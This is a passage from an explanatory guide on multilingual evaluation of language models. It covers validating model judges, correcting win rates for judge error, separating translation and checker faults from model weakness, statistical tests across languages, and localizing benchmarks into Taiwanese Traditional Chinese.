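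These results are from 2024, and Lushtaku and colleagues have since compared newer judges with votes from LMArena, using 100 English prompts and 20 leading models. Google's Gemma 4 31B and Gemini 3.1 Flash had the highest kappas, at 0.17, and GPT-5.4 nano had the lowest of the general-purpose models, at 0.11. These values are much lower than PARIKSHA's, but the models were closer in quality and each vote came from a single visitor. When the team re-annotated 200 French and English examples by hand, its own kappa was only 0.2. The paper describes the judges as outperforming that figure, but none in its table does.

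Rankings based on a judge's verdicts were also rough. Gemma's ratings of the 20 models differed from the human ratings by 54 Elo points on average, enough to make one of two equally good models appear to beat the other 58% of the time.

For other languages, Lushtaku and colleagues compared three open judges with up to 200 human votes per language. Gemma 4 31B did better than Qwen 3.5 27B in most languages. In three languages, they could not rule out that the judges were guessing, so their software excludes those languages by default. Beating chance is a useful minimum, but a judge that does so can still be far too inaccurate to separate two good models. They did not test languages with fewer than 100 votes. Most of the judges were inexpensive, and the strongest models of 2026 might do better.

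### What published studies leave out

*Challenges and Recommendations* examined how researchers use model judges outside English. Its search of titles and abstracts in the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language technology, found 650 papers that mention model judges. Of these, 49 also mention multilingual or low-resource settings, and in 33 of those 49, a model evaluated the quality of text.

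Of the 33 papers, 23 compared the judge with human or other trusted labels in at least one language. Two checked only whether the judge was consistent with itself, and eight had no direct check. The true share of unchecked judges is probably higher, because the search missed papers that use a judge but don't mention it in the title or abstract. Fifteen of the 33 papers used judges from a single model family, which was GPT in ten cases.

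Some papers used a language model as a judge without testing how well it judged text in languages other than English. Mendonca and colleagues built a judge of dialogue for five languages but compared it with human ratings only in English, where the check mattered least. Duwal and colleagues used GPT-4o as their only judge of Nepali text and justified this by citing its general multilingual ability. Another team scored Yoruba answers with three judges but no human evaluation.

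The survey ends with a checklist for authors and reviewers. The first questions are whether the model evaluates other models' output or labels data, and whether the paper's main contribution is to test or improve judges. Authors should then explain what risks the intended use involves, whether they tried several judges, and whether a simpler metric would work. For example, if a prompt requires exactly three bullet points, a checker like IFEval's is simpler and more reliable than any judge.

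Authors should list every language and its level of resources. For each language, they should state whether they validated the judge and tested the model's general ability in it, and give a margin of error. If a paper covers Hindi and Yoruba but has human labels only in Hindi, its authors would then have to state that they had not validated the judge in Yoruba.

The remaining questions are about whether speakers evaluated at least a sample in each language and how the authors dealt with disagreement. They also cover the evaluators' language skills, expertise and pay, and any cultural groups the study may represent badly.

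The checklist would expose most of the gaps that the survey found. But authors only have to say whether they validated a judge, not how well the judge did, so a team with 20 labelled examples and poor agreement could still answer yes. The checklist also has no question about the order or length of answers.

### Validating a judge for one language

A team comparing chat models in Yoruba can rule out a bad judge early with two checks that need no new human labels. The first is to swap the answers in every pair and count how often the verdict changes. In Yin's test, Gemini 2.5 Flash changed its verdict on 10.3% of pairs in English and 22.2% in mixed Chinese and English, which suggests it was a less reliable judge of the mixed text. The second is to pair each good answer with an answer to a different prompt, as in MM-Eval's scrambled reading tests. A judge that misses many of these mismatches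 is too weak in Yoruba to use.

A judge that passes still has to be compared with people on a sample of answer pairs. The sample should come from the prompts and models that the team will test, and include good, mediocre and bad answers. About 200 pairs are a reasonable start. If the judge agrees with people on 75% of them, the margin of error is about 6 points, compared with 12 for 50 pairs. Two speakers should judge every pair independently, because the judge's agreement with people is hard to interpret unless the team knows how often people agree with each other. At the rates in PARIKSHA, these 400 judgments would cost about $50 and take 33 hours.

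The team should publish percent agreement, kappa, and a table of how often the judge and the speakers chose each answer or a tie. With the table, readers can tell whether a low kappa comes from real disagreement or from nearly all the labels being the same. The table should cover Yoruba alone, because in an average over ten languages, good agreement in Hindi could hide guessing by the judge in Yoruba.

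The human sample can also correct the win rate. Leave ties aside, and let s be the share of pairs in which the judge chooses the candidate when people prefer it. Let f be the share in which the judge chooses the candidate when people prefer the baseline. If W is the win rate according to the judge and w the win rate according to people, then

W = s × w + f × (1 − w), so w = (W − f) / (s − f).

With s = 80%, f = 30% and W = 45%, the corrected win rate is 30%. The correction doubles the margin of error in W because s − f is only 0.5, and uncertainty about s and f widens it further. If s and f are equal, the judge's verdicts contain no information and no correction is possible. The values of s and f may also differ between candidates, especially if the judge favours models from its own family, so the sample needs pairs from each candidate.

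Using several judges reduces random mistakes if the judges make different ones. If three judges are each right 75% of the time and their mistakes are independent, their majority is right 84% of the time. If they all fail on the same answers, the majority is still right only 75% of the time. Fu and Liu combined three open models by majority vote. The vote was more consistent across languages than the least consistent model in eight of ten tests, but more consistent than the best model in only two. Voting therefore mainly protects against choosing a bad judge, and a team with human labels can use them to find the best judge instead. At least one judge should have open weights, so that others can repeat the test even if a provider retires its model, as OpenAI is doing with GPT-4o, the original judge for m-ArenaHard.

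The team should check separately whether the judge overrates longer answers. PARIKSHA's human raters slightly favoured them, so a judge that does the same isn't necessarily wrong. The team can take the pairs in which one answer is at least 50% longer and count how often the judge and the speakers each choose the longer one. If speakers choose it 55% of the time and the judge 75%, the judge is overrating length. The team can then adjust the win rate for length, as Dubois and colleagues did for AlpacaEval.

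If a judge does badly, asking it to explain its verdicts may help. In one of Fu and Liu's tests, this raised GPT-4o's kappa across languages from 0.25 to 0.32, while a more detailed grading guide didn't reliably help. Giving the judge a reference answer may also help. In *Challenges and Recommendations*, judges for six languages, including Telugu and Urdu, matched GPT-4o's scores better when given a reference answer, and an English reference worked better than one in the target language. Using English references suits a team with few Yoruba writers, though a judge that agrees with GPT-4o may still disagree with Yoruba speakers. If neither change helps on the human sample, the team should have people compare fewer models and use automatic scoring only for instructions that a checker can test.

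## Making scores comparable across languages

Suppose a model follows every instruction in 85% of English prompts but only 60% of Yoruba ones. The model may be worse at Yoruba, but bad translations, a checker that miscounts Yoruba words or a judge that knows little Yoruba can also lower the score, and some prompts may be harder in Yoruba. A developer deciding whether to collect more Yoruba training data needs to know how much of the 25-point gap comes from the model.

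### Separating the causes of a gap

The comparison has to start from a parallel set, because a gap between two sets of unrelated prompts could come from the prompts alone. For this reason, Jayakumar and colleagues warn against comparing scores on their locally grounded prompts even between two Indic languages. With parallel prompts, a team can correct one fault at a time and see how the gap changes. These are invented results for 300 prompts:

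| Stage | English | Yoruba | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores as first measured | 85% | 60% | 25 points |
| After people correct the checker's mistakes | 86% | 68% | 18 points |
| After human translations replace machine translations | 86% | 74% | 12 points |

For the first correction, people read the responses that the checker failed. In this example, 24 of the 120 failed Yoruba responses had in fact followed the instructions, and so had 3 of the 45 failed English responses. Auditing only the Yoruba failures would make the gap look too small. The team should also read some of the passes, since a checker that can't find a forbidden word will pass responses that contain it. If a model judge does the scoring, speakers of each language can check a sample of its verdicts.

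The 12 points that remain after both corrections are the best estimate of the model's own weakness in Yoruba. The number of points lost to the checker and the number lost to the translation are less certain, because one prompt can have both faults, and the order of the corrections then affects how many points each one recovers.

Human translation is expensive, but a random sample of 100 prompts is enough to detect a large effect. A cheaper method is back-translation, in which the team translates the Yoruba prompts back into English and tests the model on the result. Because both tests are in English, any clear drop from the model's original English score comes from translation. The result is only a rough guide, because translating back into English can introduce new errors, which add to the drop, or undo earlier ones.

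In *Déjà Vu*, Kreutzer, Briakou and colleagues (2025) tested whether translating prompts favours some models. They took 250 human-written prompts in Arabic, Chinese, English, Portuguese and Turkish, and translated them into another language and back with four translation systems. GPT-4o then compared answers from Aya Expanse 8B and Gemma 2 9B. On the original prompts, Aya's win rate was 18 percentage points higher than its loss rate. The paper's text reports that translation raised this lead to 32 points.

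That 14-point rise appears to apply only to prompts translated by Aya Expanse 32B, a larger model from the same family. The rise averaged about 7 points across the four translators and was 2 points with Google Translate, which had the best translation quality. Kreutzer and colleagues suspect that Aya 8B handles odd wording better because it was trained on more translated text. Builders should therefore avoid translating prompts with a model from the same family as one they plan to test.

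A third control, which needs no new translations, is to compare scores only on items that the model gets right in English. If the model fails one of these items in the other language, the cause can't be that the task is beyond it. In Thellmann and colleagues' study of DeepL translations, a translation error lowered accuracy on such items by 6–11 points, compared with 6–8 points on all items. They also marked faults in the English originals, such as a science question that said "terrestrial plants" instead of "terrestrial planets", a mistake the German translation kept. A fault like this can lower both scores, so it explains less of the gap between them than a translation error does.

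### Prompts that are unusually hard in one language

Even a good translation can make one prompt much harder without changing the difficulty of the next. Designers of school and aptitude tests call this differential item functioning, which means that an item is harder or easier in one language than the overall difference between the languages would predict.

The usual way to measure it starts from the Rasch model, which resembles Bradley–Terry with a model competing against a prompt:

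P(model passes the prompt) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

Suppose that prompts are generally 1.0 harder in Yoruba on this scale. These invented figures show which prompts stand out:

| Prompt | Difficulty in English | Difficulty in Yoruba | Shift beyond the general 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write three bullet points | −1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Use no commas | 0.0 | 1.1 | +0.1 |
| Use a keyword ten times | 0.5 | 4.0 | +2.5 |
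| Avoid a keyword | −0.5 | −1.5 | −2.0 |

A shift of +2.5 in difficulty cuts a 50% chance of passing to 8%. This shift may have occurred because the prompt and the checker use different words. The last prompt has become suspiciously easy, which could happen if the checker never found the forbidden word.

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages*, applied this method to two translated benchmarks, with about 100 models on each. MGSM has 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages, and their version of Global MMLU has 400 exam questions in 7. To estimate the general difference from English, they used the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking varied least across languages. They then tested each remaining item for an extra shift.

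On average, 48.3% of the MGSM items and 31.8% of the Global MMLU items had a significant shift. Swahili had the highest shares, at 63% on MGSM and 69% on Global MMLU, and Telugu also reached 63% on MGSM. On items with a significant shift, the chance of a correct answer changed by about 38 percentage points on average. Neither benchmark tests instruction following, and all the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so the shares may differ for IFEval and for larger models.

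Dhar and colleagues attribute these shifts to translation and suggest retranslating or removing the items. But a perfectly translated item can also shift if models handle its English vocabulary well and its Swahili vocabulary badly. Removing that item would hide a real weakness and raise the Swahili score. A team should use the test to choose which items a speaker reads first, and change an item only if the speaker finds something wrong with it.

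Fitting the Rasch model requires results from many models. A team with ten models can use a simpler method and make two lists, one of prompts that at least eight models pass in English and at most two pass in Yoruba, and one of prompts that at least eight pass in Yoruba and at most two pass in English.

### Scores on 321 parallel prompts

The table gives prompt-level accuracy, under loose scoring, on the 321 prompts that survived in all 14 languages of IndicIFEval-Trans, by Jayakumar and colleagues.

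| Model | English | Indic average | Hindi | Sanskrit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.3 | 90.0 | 91.0 | 86.3 |
| GPT-5 | 95.0 | 88.9 | 92.8 | 80.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.3 | 87.5 | 89.7 | 79.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 91.9 | 79.8 | 88.8 | 70.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.2 | 76.1 | 85.0 | 64.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91.6 | 72.0 | 79.4 | 67.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.6 | 38.2 | 53.6 | 32.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 65.1 | 26.1 | 38.0 | 22.1 |
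| Llama 3.2 1B | 54.2 | 18.3 | 27.1 | 20.6 |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro date from 2025 and already have successors, so these figures don't show the limit of what models can do. The small models' results matter more to someone who wants to run a model on a phone or a cheap server. Llama 3.1 8B looks usable in English but follows every instruction in fewer than 40% of Indic prompts.

Sanskrit has the lowest average score of the 14 languages across all 22 models tested. The translations may account for some of this, since the Sanskrit reviewer corrected more keywords than any other reviewer. Models also did particularly badly when a Sanskrit prompt required an English response.

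Measuring the gap between languages in points can make strong models look more consistent than they are. GPT-5's Indic average is 6.1 points below its English score, and Gemma 3 27B's is 12.1. But GPT-5 fails 11.1% of Indic prompts and 5.0% of English ones, while Gemma fails 23.9% and 11.8%, so each fails about twice as often in Indic languages. On the Rasch scale, both gaps are about 0.85. GPT-5 is clearly the better model, but its gap in points is smaller mostly because its scores are closer to 100%.

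The common set may also understate the gap. It includes only prompts that survived translation into 14 languages, so prompts that are easy to translate are probably overrepresented. The team could test this by comparing models' English scores on the 321 included prompts and the excluded ones.

Model settings also have to match across languages. Turning on reasoning raised the Qwen3 models' scores by roughly 5 to 8 points and narrowed their gap with English, except for the smallest model. Testing a model with reasoning in English but without it in Hindi would create a score gap caused by the setting, not the language.

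### Testing a difference of seven prompts

With 321 prompts, a score of 89% has a 95% margin of error of about 3.4 points:

1.96 × √(0.89 × 0.11 / 321) ≈ 0.034.

GPT-5 passed 305 prompts in English and 298 in Hindi, a difference of seven. To judge whether the model is really worse in Hindi, a team has to know which prompts it failed. The published totals don't include this, so the disagreements here are invented:

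| | Passed in Hindi | Failed in Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| Passed in English | 290 | 15 |
| Failed in English | 8 | 8 |

McNemar's test, a test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the 23 prompts on which the model's results differ between the two languages. These split 15 to 8. If the model were equally good in both languages, it would be as likely to pass each of these prompts in one language as in the other, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 21% of the time. The split is therefore not clear evidence of a difference. The gap is 2.2 points, with a 95% interval from −0.7 to 5.1.

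The same totals would be good evidence of a real difference if the model had failed seven prompts only in Hindi and none only in English, because the probability would then be 1.6%. Pairing usually narrows the margin of error because the same prompts tend to be difficult in both languages. In the invented example, treating the two scores as unrelated would widen the margin from 2.9 to 3.7 points.

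Total scores alone can be enough to show that a larger gap is statistically significant. GPT-5 failed only 16 English prompts, so it can have passed at most 16 prompts in another language that it failed in English. Even in that worst case, a gap of 15 prompts is significant at the 5% level. Eleven of the 14 languages, all except Hindi, Nepali and Bengali, have gaps at least that large. The gap for Sanskrit is 47 prompts.

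Testing 14 languages also raises the risk of false alarms. With a 5% threshold for each test, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 51% if the tests were independent and there were no real differences. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Without the results for each prompt, only the gaps in Sanskrit, Tamil and Urdu are certain to be significant after that correction.

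An average score over 321 prompts in 14 languages is less precise than one over 4,494 independent prompts, because a prompt that is confusing in Hindi is probably confusing in Marathi too. A clustered bootstrap accounts for this by repeatedly drawing random samples of prompts, each with all its language versions, and measuring how much the average varies across samples.

Many benchmarks are too small to detect small differences between languages. If English and Hindi results continued to differ on 7% of prompts and the true gap were 2.2 points, a team would need about 1,200 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting it. Kreutzer and colleagues found that most multilingual tests of generated text have fewer than 500 prompts per language. Machine translation research has found that about 1,500 source sentences are usually enough to rank even close systems. Kreutzer and colleagues also warn that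 a large test can make a tiny difference statistically significant, and few Hindi users would notice a gap of half a point.

### Win rates against a baseline

A candidate's win rate can be higher in a language where its answers are worse, because the win rate also depends on the baseline's answers. Suppose we could measure answer quality on the same scale in every language. In English, the candidate and the baseline both score 2, so each wins half the time. In Yoruba, the candidate scores 0 and the baseline scores −1. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the candidate's win rate rises to 73%, although its Yoruba answers are much worse than its English ones.

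This probably explains much of the variation across languages that Kreutzer and colleagues found when they compared Aya Expanse 8B with Qwen2.5 7B on m-ArenaHard, using GPT-4o as the judge. Aya's win rate minus its loss rate ranged from −21 percentage points in English to +93 in Hebrew. Without ties, that would mean winning about 40% of comparisons in English and 96% in Hebrew. A few Hebrew prompts were enough to separate the two models, but 300 Chinese prompts were not, so the number of prompts a team needs also depends on the language.

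The mix of prompts also affects win rates. In the four languages that Kreutzer and colleagues examined more closely, Aya won more often on short prompts and Qwen on long ones. Qwen also won on mathematics, machine learning and puzzles, while Aya won in every other category. If one language's test had more mathematics than another's, Aya's win rate would differ between them even if each model were equally good in both languages.

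The best judge also depends on the language. Kreutzer and colleagues compared four judges with human votes in 18 languages. GPT-4o and Command A each agreed best with people in six languages, GPT-4 Turbo in five and Aya Expanse 32B in one. A team choosing a model for Turkish users should therefore use the best judge for Turkish. A team comparing Turkish with English needs an absolute measure, such as the share of answers that speakers of each language consider good enough to use. This measure doesn't depend on a rival model, though speakers of different languages may set different standards.

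### Averages and the worst language

*MAXIFE* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested models from 2023 and 2024 on 795 parallel prompts in 23 languages. Programs checked instructions about features such as length and keywords, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged style and tone. The main score, called "loose", gives partial credit for instructions that a model nearly follows, unlike IFEval's score of the same name. The averages below are calculated from the published scores for each language.

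| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| English | 86.2 | 84.9 |
| Swedish | 89.6 | 87.6 |
| Quechua | 39.5 | 68.2 |
| Average of 23 languages | 79.3 | 80.1 |
| Average without Quechua | 81.1 | 80.6 |

The averages differ by less than a point, but a Quechua speaker would find the two models very different. Leaving Quechua out of the average also changes which model scores higher. Both models have successors, but the same can happen with any two models whose averages are close.

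Prompts in a parallel set aren't necessarily equally difficult in every language. GPT-4o scored higher in Swedish, Filipino, Romanian and Portuguese than in English, but it is unlikely to really follow instructions better in Filipino. Some of these differences may be due to chance, but translation or checking may also have made the Filipino version easier.

The choice of languages can inflate a benchmark's average score. Rajaee (2025) machine-translated datasets for four tasks into 198 languages and found that results on the languages usually chosen for benchmarks overestimate how well models perform in low-resource ones. Benchmark builders tend to choose languages with good translation software and available reviewers, which are often the languages models handle best.

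Scores for groups of languages are more informative than one average, but the groups need clear definitions. Kreutzer and colleagues regrouped results from a leaderboard of European languages by number of speakers. Mixtral 8x7B ranked second on average over all the languages but fourth in the "low" group. That group included Danish and Finnish, which have few speakers but plenty of text.

An average weighted by the number of users can help a company choose one model for all its customers, but Quechua's score has almost no effect on it. It is better to publish every language's score and show the lowest beside the average.

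### Instruction, content and response languages

An ordinary Yoruba benchmark has Yoruba instructions and expects Yoruba responses, so a low score doesn't show whether the model had trouble reading Yoruba or writing it. Many requests also include a text for the model to work on. For example, a worker in Lagos might ask in Yoruba for an English summary of a French email, which makes Yoruba the instruction language, French the content language and English the response language.

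*Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) varies the language of each of the three roles independently. Its benchmark, MTM-Bench, has 90 short tasks, such as finding the final date in a message that changes the date twice. Each task appears in all 27 ways of assigning English, Spanish and Chinese to the roles. A response succeeds only if its meaning, language and format are all correct. The table shows the average success rate of 20 models for each language in each role.

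| Language | As instruction | As content | As response |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 74.4% | 72.9% | 81.9% |
| Spanish | 75.5% | 75.8% | 71.1% |
| Chinese | 73.7% | 75.0% | 70.6% |

Changing the response language moved the average by up to 11.3 points, compared with 2.9 for the content language and 1.8 for the instruction language. A clustered bootstrap over the tasks gave an interval of 8.3 to 15.6 points for the response language, and the intervals for the other two were both below 5 points.

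The success rate also depends on how the languages are combined. It was 82.9% when the instruction, content and response were all in the same language, and 79.5% when only the instruction was in a different one. When the content and response were in different languages, it was between 69.4% and 74.6%. A model can copy names and phrases if it answers in the language of the content, but otherwise it has to translate them.

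Strict scoring explains part of the effect. In the tasks that tested whether a response stayed in one language, "Room 327" made a Spanish or Chinese response fail, while "327" alone was acceptable. Zhan and colleagues applied a more relaxed rule to some of these responses, all from tasks with English instructions and content. The Spanish success rate rose from 55.0% to 63.7%, which closed about a quarter of its gap with English. The Chinese rate barely changed. The team had no native Spanish speaker, so translation problems may account for some of the remaining Spanish gap.

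*IFMTBench* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of the instruction language by keeping everything else fixed. Models had to translate a text while obeying requirements such as preserving JSON or using terms from a glossary. Each request was given in seven languages: Chinese, English, French, German, Japanese, Korean and Spanish. When a request had one requirement, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 90% and 93% in all seven. Qwen3.5 0.8B scored 47% with English instructions and 36% with Korean ones. The average spread across languages was about 5 points, generally smaller for larger models.

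Both benchmarks cover only languages with plenty of text, where a good model rarely misunderstands an instruction. In languages with less text, understanding the instruction can be a bigger obstacle. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo its prompts in English and asked for responses in the other languages, its average score rose from 31.5% to 52.7% in their low-resource group but only from 68.0% to 68.6% in the high-resource group. Scores on prompts written in languages such as Kyrgyz evidently understated what this older model could do in those languages.

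English instructions may help some models more than others. Liu and colleagues tried them on a small sample with their five models, then ran the full experiment only on the two for which they had worked relatively well. A team should test instructions in both languages before telling Kyrgyz speakers to write theirs in English.

IndicIFEval's prompts about capital letters use the opposite combination, Indic instructions with English responses. The 28-point loss in Hindi was an average over very different models. Across the Indic languages, the Gemma models lost 8 points on average, but the Llama and Aya models lost more than 50. A Llama model that fails such a prompt may write good English when asked in English, so the failure shouldn't count as evidence that it writes bad Hindi.

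The English baseline can also be too low. When English prompts asked for a response in another language, Gemma models often added translations in brackets. Many readers would find these helpful, but they broke the instruction. With Indic prompts, the models did this less and apparently scored 11 points higher on such instructions.

To locate a weakness in Yoruba, a team can run the same prompts in four versions, pairing English or Yoruba instructions with English or Yoruba responses. If only the Yoruba responses score badly, the model has trouble writing Yoruba. If Yoruba instructions lower the score even when the response is in English, the model has trouble understanding Yoruba. Every prompt should state the response language.

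### A reporting standard

Researchers in machine translation faced many of these problems earlier. For years, different programs calculated BLEU, a common measure of translation quality, in slightly different ways, so papers' scores weren't comparable. SacreBLEU, released in 2018, standardized the calculation and attached a short record of the settings to every score. Kreutzer and colleagues recommend similar openness in evaluating language models, including publishing the exact prompts, the code and the models' outputs.

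The wording of the instructions should be recorded because it can change both scores and rankings. In one comparison, three models answered the same German multiple-choice questions with three versions of the English instructions. Aya Expanse 8B scored 48.9% with one version and 42.4% with another, and the order of the models changed. The scores are consistent with a set of 139 questions. If that was the size, the leading models under each wording were often only one to three questions apart, and the test was too small to rank them reliably even with fixed wording.

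The recommendation to prefer prompts originally written in the target language conflicts with the need for parallel prompts. If a benchmark includes both kinds, only the translated prompts can support claims about the score gap with English.

A team that publishes scores in several languages should include:

- the number and origin of the prompts, who checked them, and how many each language lost
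- the languages of the instructions, content and responses, with the exact wording
- the versions of the model, checker and judge, and whether reasoning was on
- every language's score with a margin of error, including the lowest
- for each claimed gap, the number of prompts that favoured each language, and how many languages the team tested
- how many passes and failures people read in each language, and how many they overturned
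- the baseline for any win rate, with no comparison of win rates between languages
- the response and result for every prompt, so that others can repeat the tests

The team already has most of this information. For the audit, a speaker needs a little over three hours to read 50 failures and 50 passes at two minutes each. With the invented disagreements from the earlier example, the core of GPT-5's Hindi entry could read: "321 parallel prompts, loose scoring. English 95.0%, Hindi 92.8%. English better on 15 prompts, Hindi on 8. Difference 2.2 points (95% interval −0.7 to 5.1)."

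## Traditional Chinese as used in Taiwan

Taiwan has enough text and annotators but too few evaluation sets. Mainland China has many more, in Simplified characters, and free software can convert a whole benchmark to Traditional characters in seconds. A Taiwanese reader would notice problems with the words, dates and institutions in the converted benchmark, even though it looks finished to anyone who can't read Chinese.

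### What conversion misses

When mainland China simplified its script in the 1950s, it often merged several characters into one, so converting back means working out which one the writer meant. The Simplified 发 can be 發 ("send out") or 髮 ("hair"), and 干 can be 乾 ("dry"), 幹 ("do") or 干 ("interfere"). A program that replaces each character with a fixed counterpart misspells 理髮 ("haircut") as 理發. OpenCC, an open-source converter, avoids most of these errors by looking up whole words. *BAILONG* (Chen and Li, 2024) used OpenCC to convert Simplified training data and to replace some mainland expressions with Taiwanese ones.

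Text in Traditional characters can still use mainland vocabulary. Mainland writers call software 軟件 and a network 網絡, while Taiwanese writers call them 軟體 and 網路. A search for Simplified characters won't find 軟件, because both of its characters are Traditional. Words that both places use with different meanings are harder to fix. 質量 usually means "quality" on the mainland but "mass" in Taiwan, so replacing it everywhere would introduce errors into physics questions.

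Even Taiwanese teams miss such words. *The Breeze 2 Herd of Models* (Hsu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes two models that MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip designer, trained for Traditional Chinese. In one demonstration, Breeze2 3B and Llama 3.2 3B are asked to make an email about the progress of a 項目 more formal. This is the mainland word for a project. In Taiwan it usually means an item, and an office worker would write 專案. Both answers keep 項目, and the report's comparison of them doesn't mention it.

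Taiwan also has its own calendar, the Minguo calendar, which counts years from the founding of the Republic of China in 1912. The Minguo year is the Western year minus 1911, so 2026 is 民國115年. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.3 70B read 115年, without the prefix 民國, as 2027. Mistral Large gave an unrelated date, but converted the year correctly when the prefix was included. These mistakes are easy to miss because a wrong date looks like any other date. By contrast, when the same Llama model wrote the name of Zuoying station (左營) as 左翐, with an invented character, any booking system would have rejected it.

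Some differences are in what words mean locally rather than how they are spelled. A Taiwanese cashier who asks whether a customer wants to use a 載具 (literally "carrier") is asking whether to store the receipt electronically, for example on the customer's phone. When Lin and Chen (2023), in *TAIWAN-LLM*, asked ChatGPT about this, it explained the question as an offer of a shopping bag. A converter could not have prevented this error, because the question contained nothing to convert.

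Legal questions also depend on local terms and rules. In *TW-LegalBench*, Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to translate the 2024 multiple-choice questions from Taiwanese law exams into English and Simplified Chinese, then tested GPT-4o on the original and both translations. Average accuracy was similar across the three versions, but results differed by area of law. With the English version, GPT-4o did better on laws modelled on American ones and worse on rules with specifically Taiwanese thresholds. The Simplified Chinese version replaced some formal terms with everyday ones, which raised accuracy on inheritance tax and lowered it on land law.

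### One prompt from Simplified to Taiwanese Chinese

Take this invented prompt in Simplified Chinese:

请以居委会的名义写一则通知：2026年10月1日国庆节为老人免费理发，可用手机软件预约。“软件”至少出现两次，全文不超过150字。

("Write a notice from the residents' committee: on National Day, 1 October 2026, older people can get a free haircut, which they can book with phone software. Use the word 'software' at least twice and at most 150 characters in all.")

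The table follows the four parts that cause trouble.

| Step | Haircut | Software | National Day | Issuer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified original | 理发 | 软件 | 2026年10月1日国庆节 | 居委会 |
| Conversion by character | 理發 (misspelt) | 軟件 | 2026年10月1日國慶節 | 居委會 |
| Conversion by word | 理髮 | 軟件 | 2026年10月1日國慶節 | 居委會 |
| Vocabulary repair | 理髮 | 軟體 | 2026年10月1日國慶日 | 居委會 |
| Localization | 理髮 | 軟體 | 民國115年10月10日國慶日 | 里辦公處 |

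The finished prompt reads:

請以里辦公處的名義寫一則通知：民國115年10月10日國慶日為長者免費理髮，可用手機軟體預約。「軟體」至少出現兩次，全文不超過150字。

Localization moves the event to Taiwan's National Day, 10 October. It also replaces the residents' committee, a mainland institution, with the office of a 里, an urban neighbourhood with an elected head. Localization should come after conversion, because the Simplified 里 can also stand for 裡 ("inside"), and a converter might produce 裡辦公處 instead of 里辦公處.

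The checker's required word has to change from 軟件 to 軟體 along with the prompt. Otherwise a correct notice fails, as the Spanish response about "zapatillas" did when the checker counted "tenis". The length limit can stay because it counts characters. If the required word were "Taiwan", the checker would have to accept both 台灣 and 臺灣, since both spellings are common.

Translating directly from English avoids the conversion step and the errors already in a Simplified translation. However, translation software can also produce mainland words in Traditional characters, so a Taiwanese reader has to check the vocabulary either way.

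### Open-ended tests since 2023

The early Taiwanese chat tests were small. *Advancing the Evaluation of Traditional Chinese Language Models* (Hsu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) mentions a translation of the 80 questions from Vicuna, an early English chat test. Hsu and Liu's team tested their own models on TAIDE-14, which came from a government-backed project to build a Taiwanese chat model. GPT-4 wrote its prompts from a given task, subject area and keywords, and human experts checked them. Chen and Li then made Bailong-bench, whose tasks include writing, translation, harmful requests and multi-turn conversation. MediaTek's researchers used MT-Bench-tw, a translation of MT-Bench that changes tasks such as "Start each sentence with the letter A".

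| Test | Size | Source of the prompts | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAIDE-14 | 140 prompts in 14 tasks | GPT-4, checked by experts | GPT-4, scores from 1 to 6 |
| Bailong-bench | 140 prompts in 14 categories, some in English | its developers | GPT-4 Turbo, scores from 0 to 10 |
| MT-Bench-tw | based on MT-Bench's 80 two-turn questions | translated from English and adjusted | GPT-4, later GPT-4o, scores from 1 to 10 |

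None of the reports describes comparing the judge's scores with Taiwanese readers' judgments, so the scores show only which Traditional Chinese answers GPT models prefer. For TAIDE-14, GPT-4 wrote the prompts and judged the answers.

A six-point scale also produces many ties. On TAIDE-14, MediaTek's Model 7-C-Chat beat GPT-3.5 on 19 of the 140 prompts and tied on 53. Its win rate is 22% excluding ties and 33% if each tie counts as half a win, so the paper's win-rate chart would be hard to compare with one that treats ties differently.

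Bailong-bench shows why a team shouldn't rely on its own test. Chen and Li trained Bailong-instruct 7B at Innolux, a Taiwanese display manufacturer. The model scored 9.35 on their Bailong-bench, almost level with GPT-3.5 at 9.39. On five other Traditional Chinese tests with the same judge, it averaged 5.0 and GPT-3.5 averaged 6.5. The Bailong-bench prompts may have been too easy to separate the models, or too similar to Bailong's training data.

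Chen and Li also told the judge to give zero to any answer containing Simplified characters. Taiwanese users would probably dislike such answers, but the rule combines answer quality and script in one score. If a model's answers each deserve 8 out of 10 but one in ten contains a Simplified character, its average falls to 7.2, the same as that of a model whose answers are all slightly worse but entirely in Traditional characters. It would be better to count Simplified characters with a program and report the result separately.

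In MT-Bench-tw, the judge's instructions state only that answers in Traditional Chinese are "more favourable", which leaves the size of the penalty for other answers to GPT-4. Neither test tells the judge to consider vocabulary, so an answer full of mainland terms such as 軟件 and 網絡 could get full marks. This may have affected the scores for writing, where local usage should matter a lot. In *Breeze-7B Technical Report* (Hsu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), MediaTek's Breeze-7B scored 5.9 for writing, while Qwen1.5-7B, from the mainland company Alibaba, scored 8.0. Qwen may have written better, but a Taiwanese panel might have found a smaller gap.

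Changing the judge makes scores hard to compare over time. Breeze-7B scored 6.0 on MT-Bench-tw and 7.4 on English MT-Bench in the 2024 report. The 2025 Breeze 2 report gives 5.43 and 6.49 for what appears to be the same model, with GPT-4o as the judge instead of GPT-4. The Chinese questions may also have changed, since the 2024 report describes "slight adjustments" to the translation and the 2025 report describes "detailed manual rewriting". But the English score fell more than the Chinese score, which suggests that the judge caused most of the drop.

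In the 2025 report, Breeze2 8B scored 5.64 on MT-Bench-tw and Llama 3.1 8B scored 5.54. If scores typically vary by about 2.5 points from one question to the next, an average over 80 questions has a margin of error of about half a point. A lead of 0.1 would then be too small to show that the Taiwanese model is better at chat.

### Function calls and law exams

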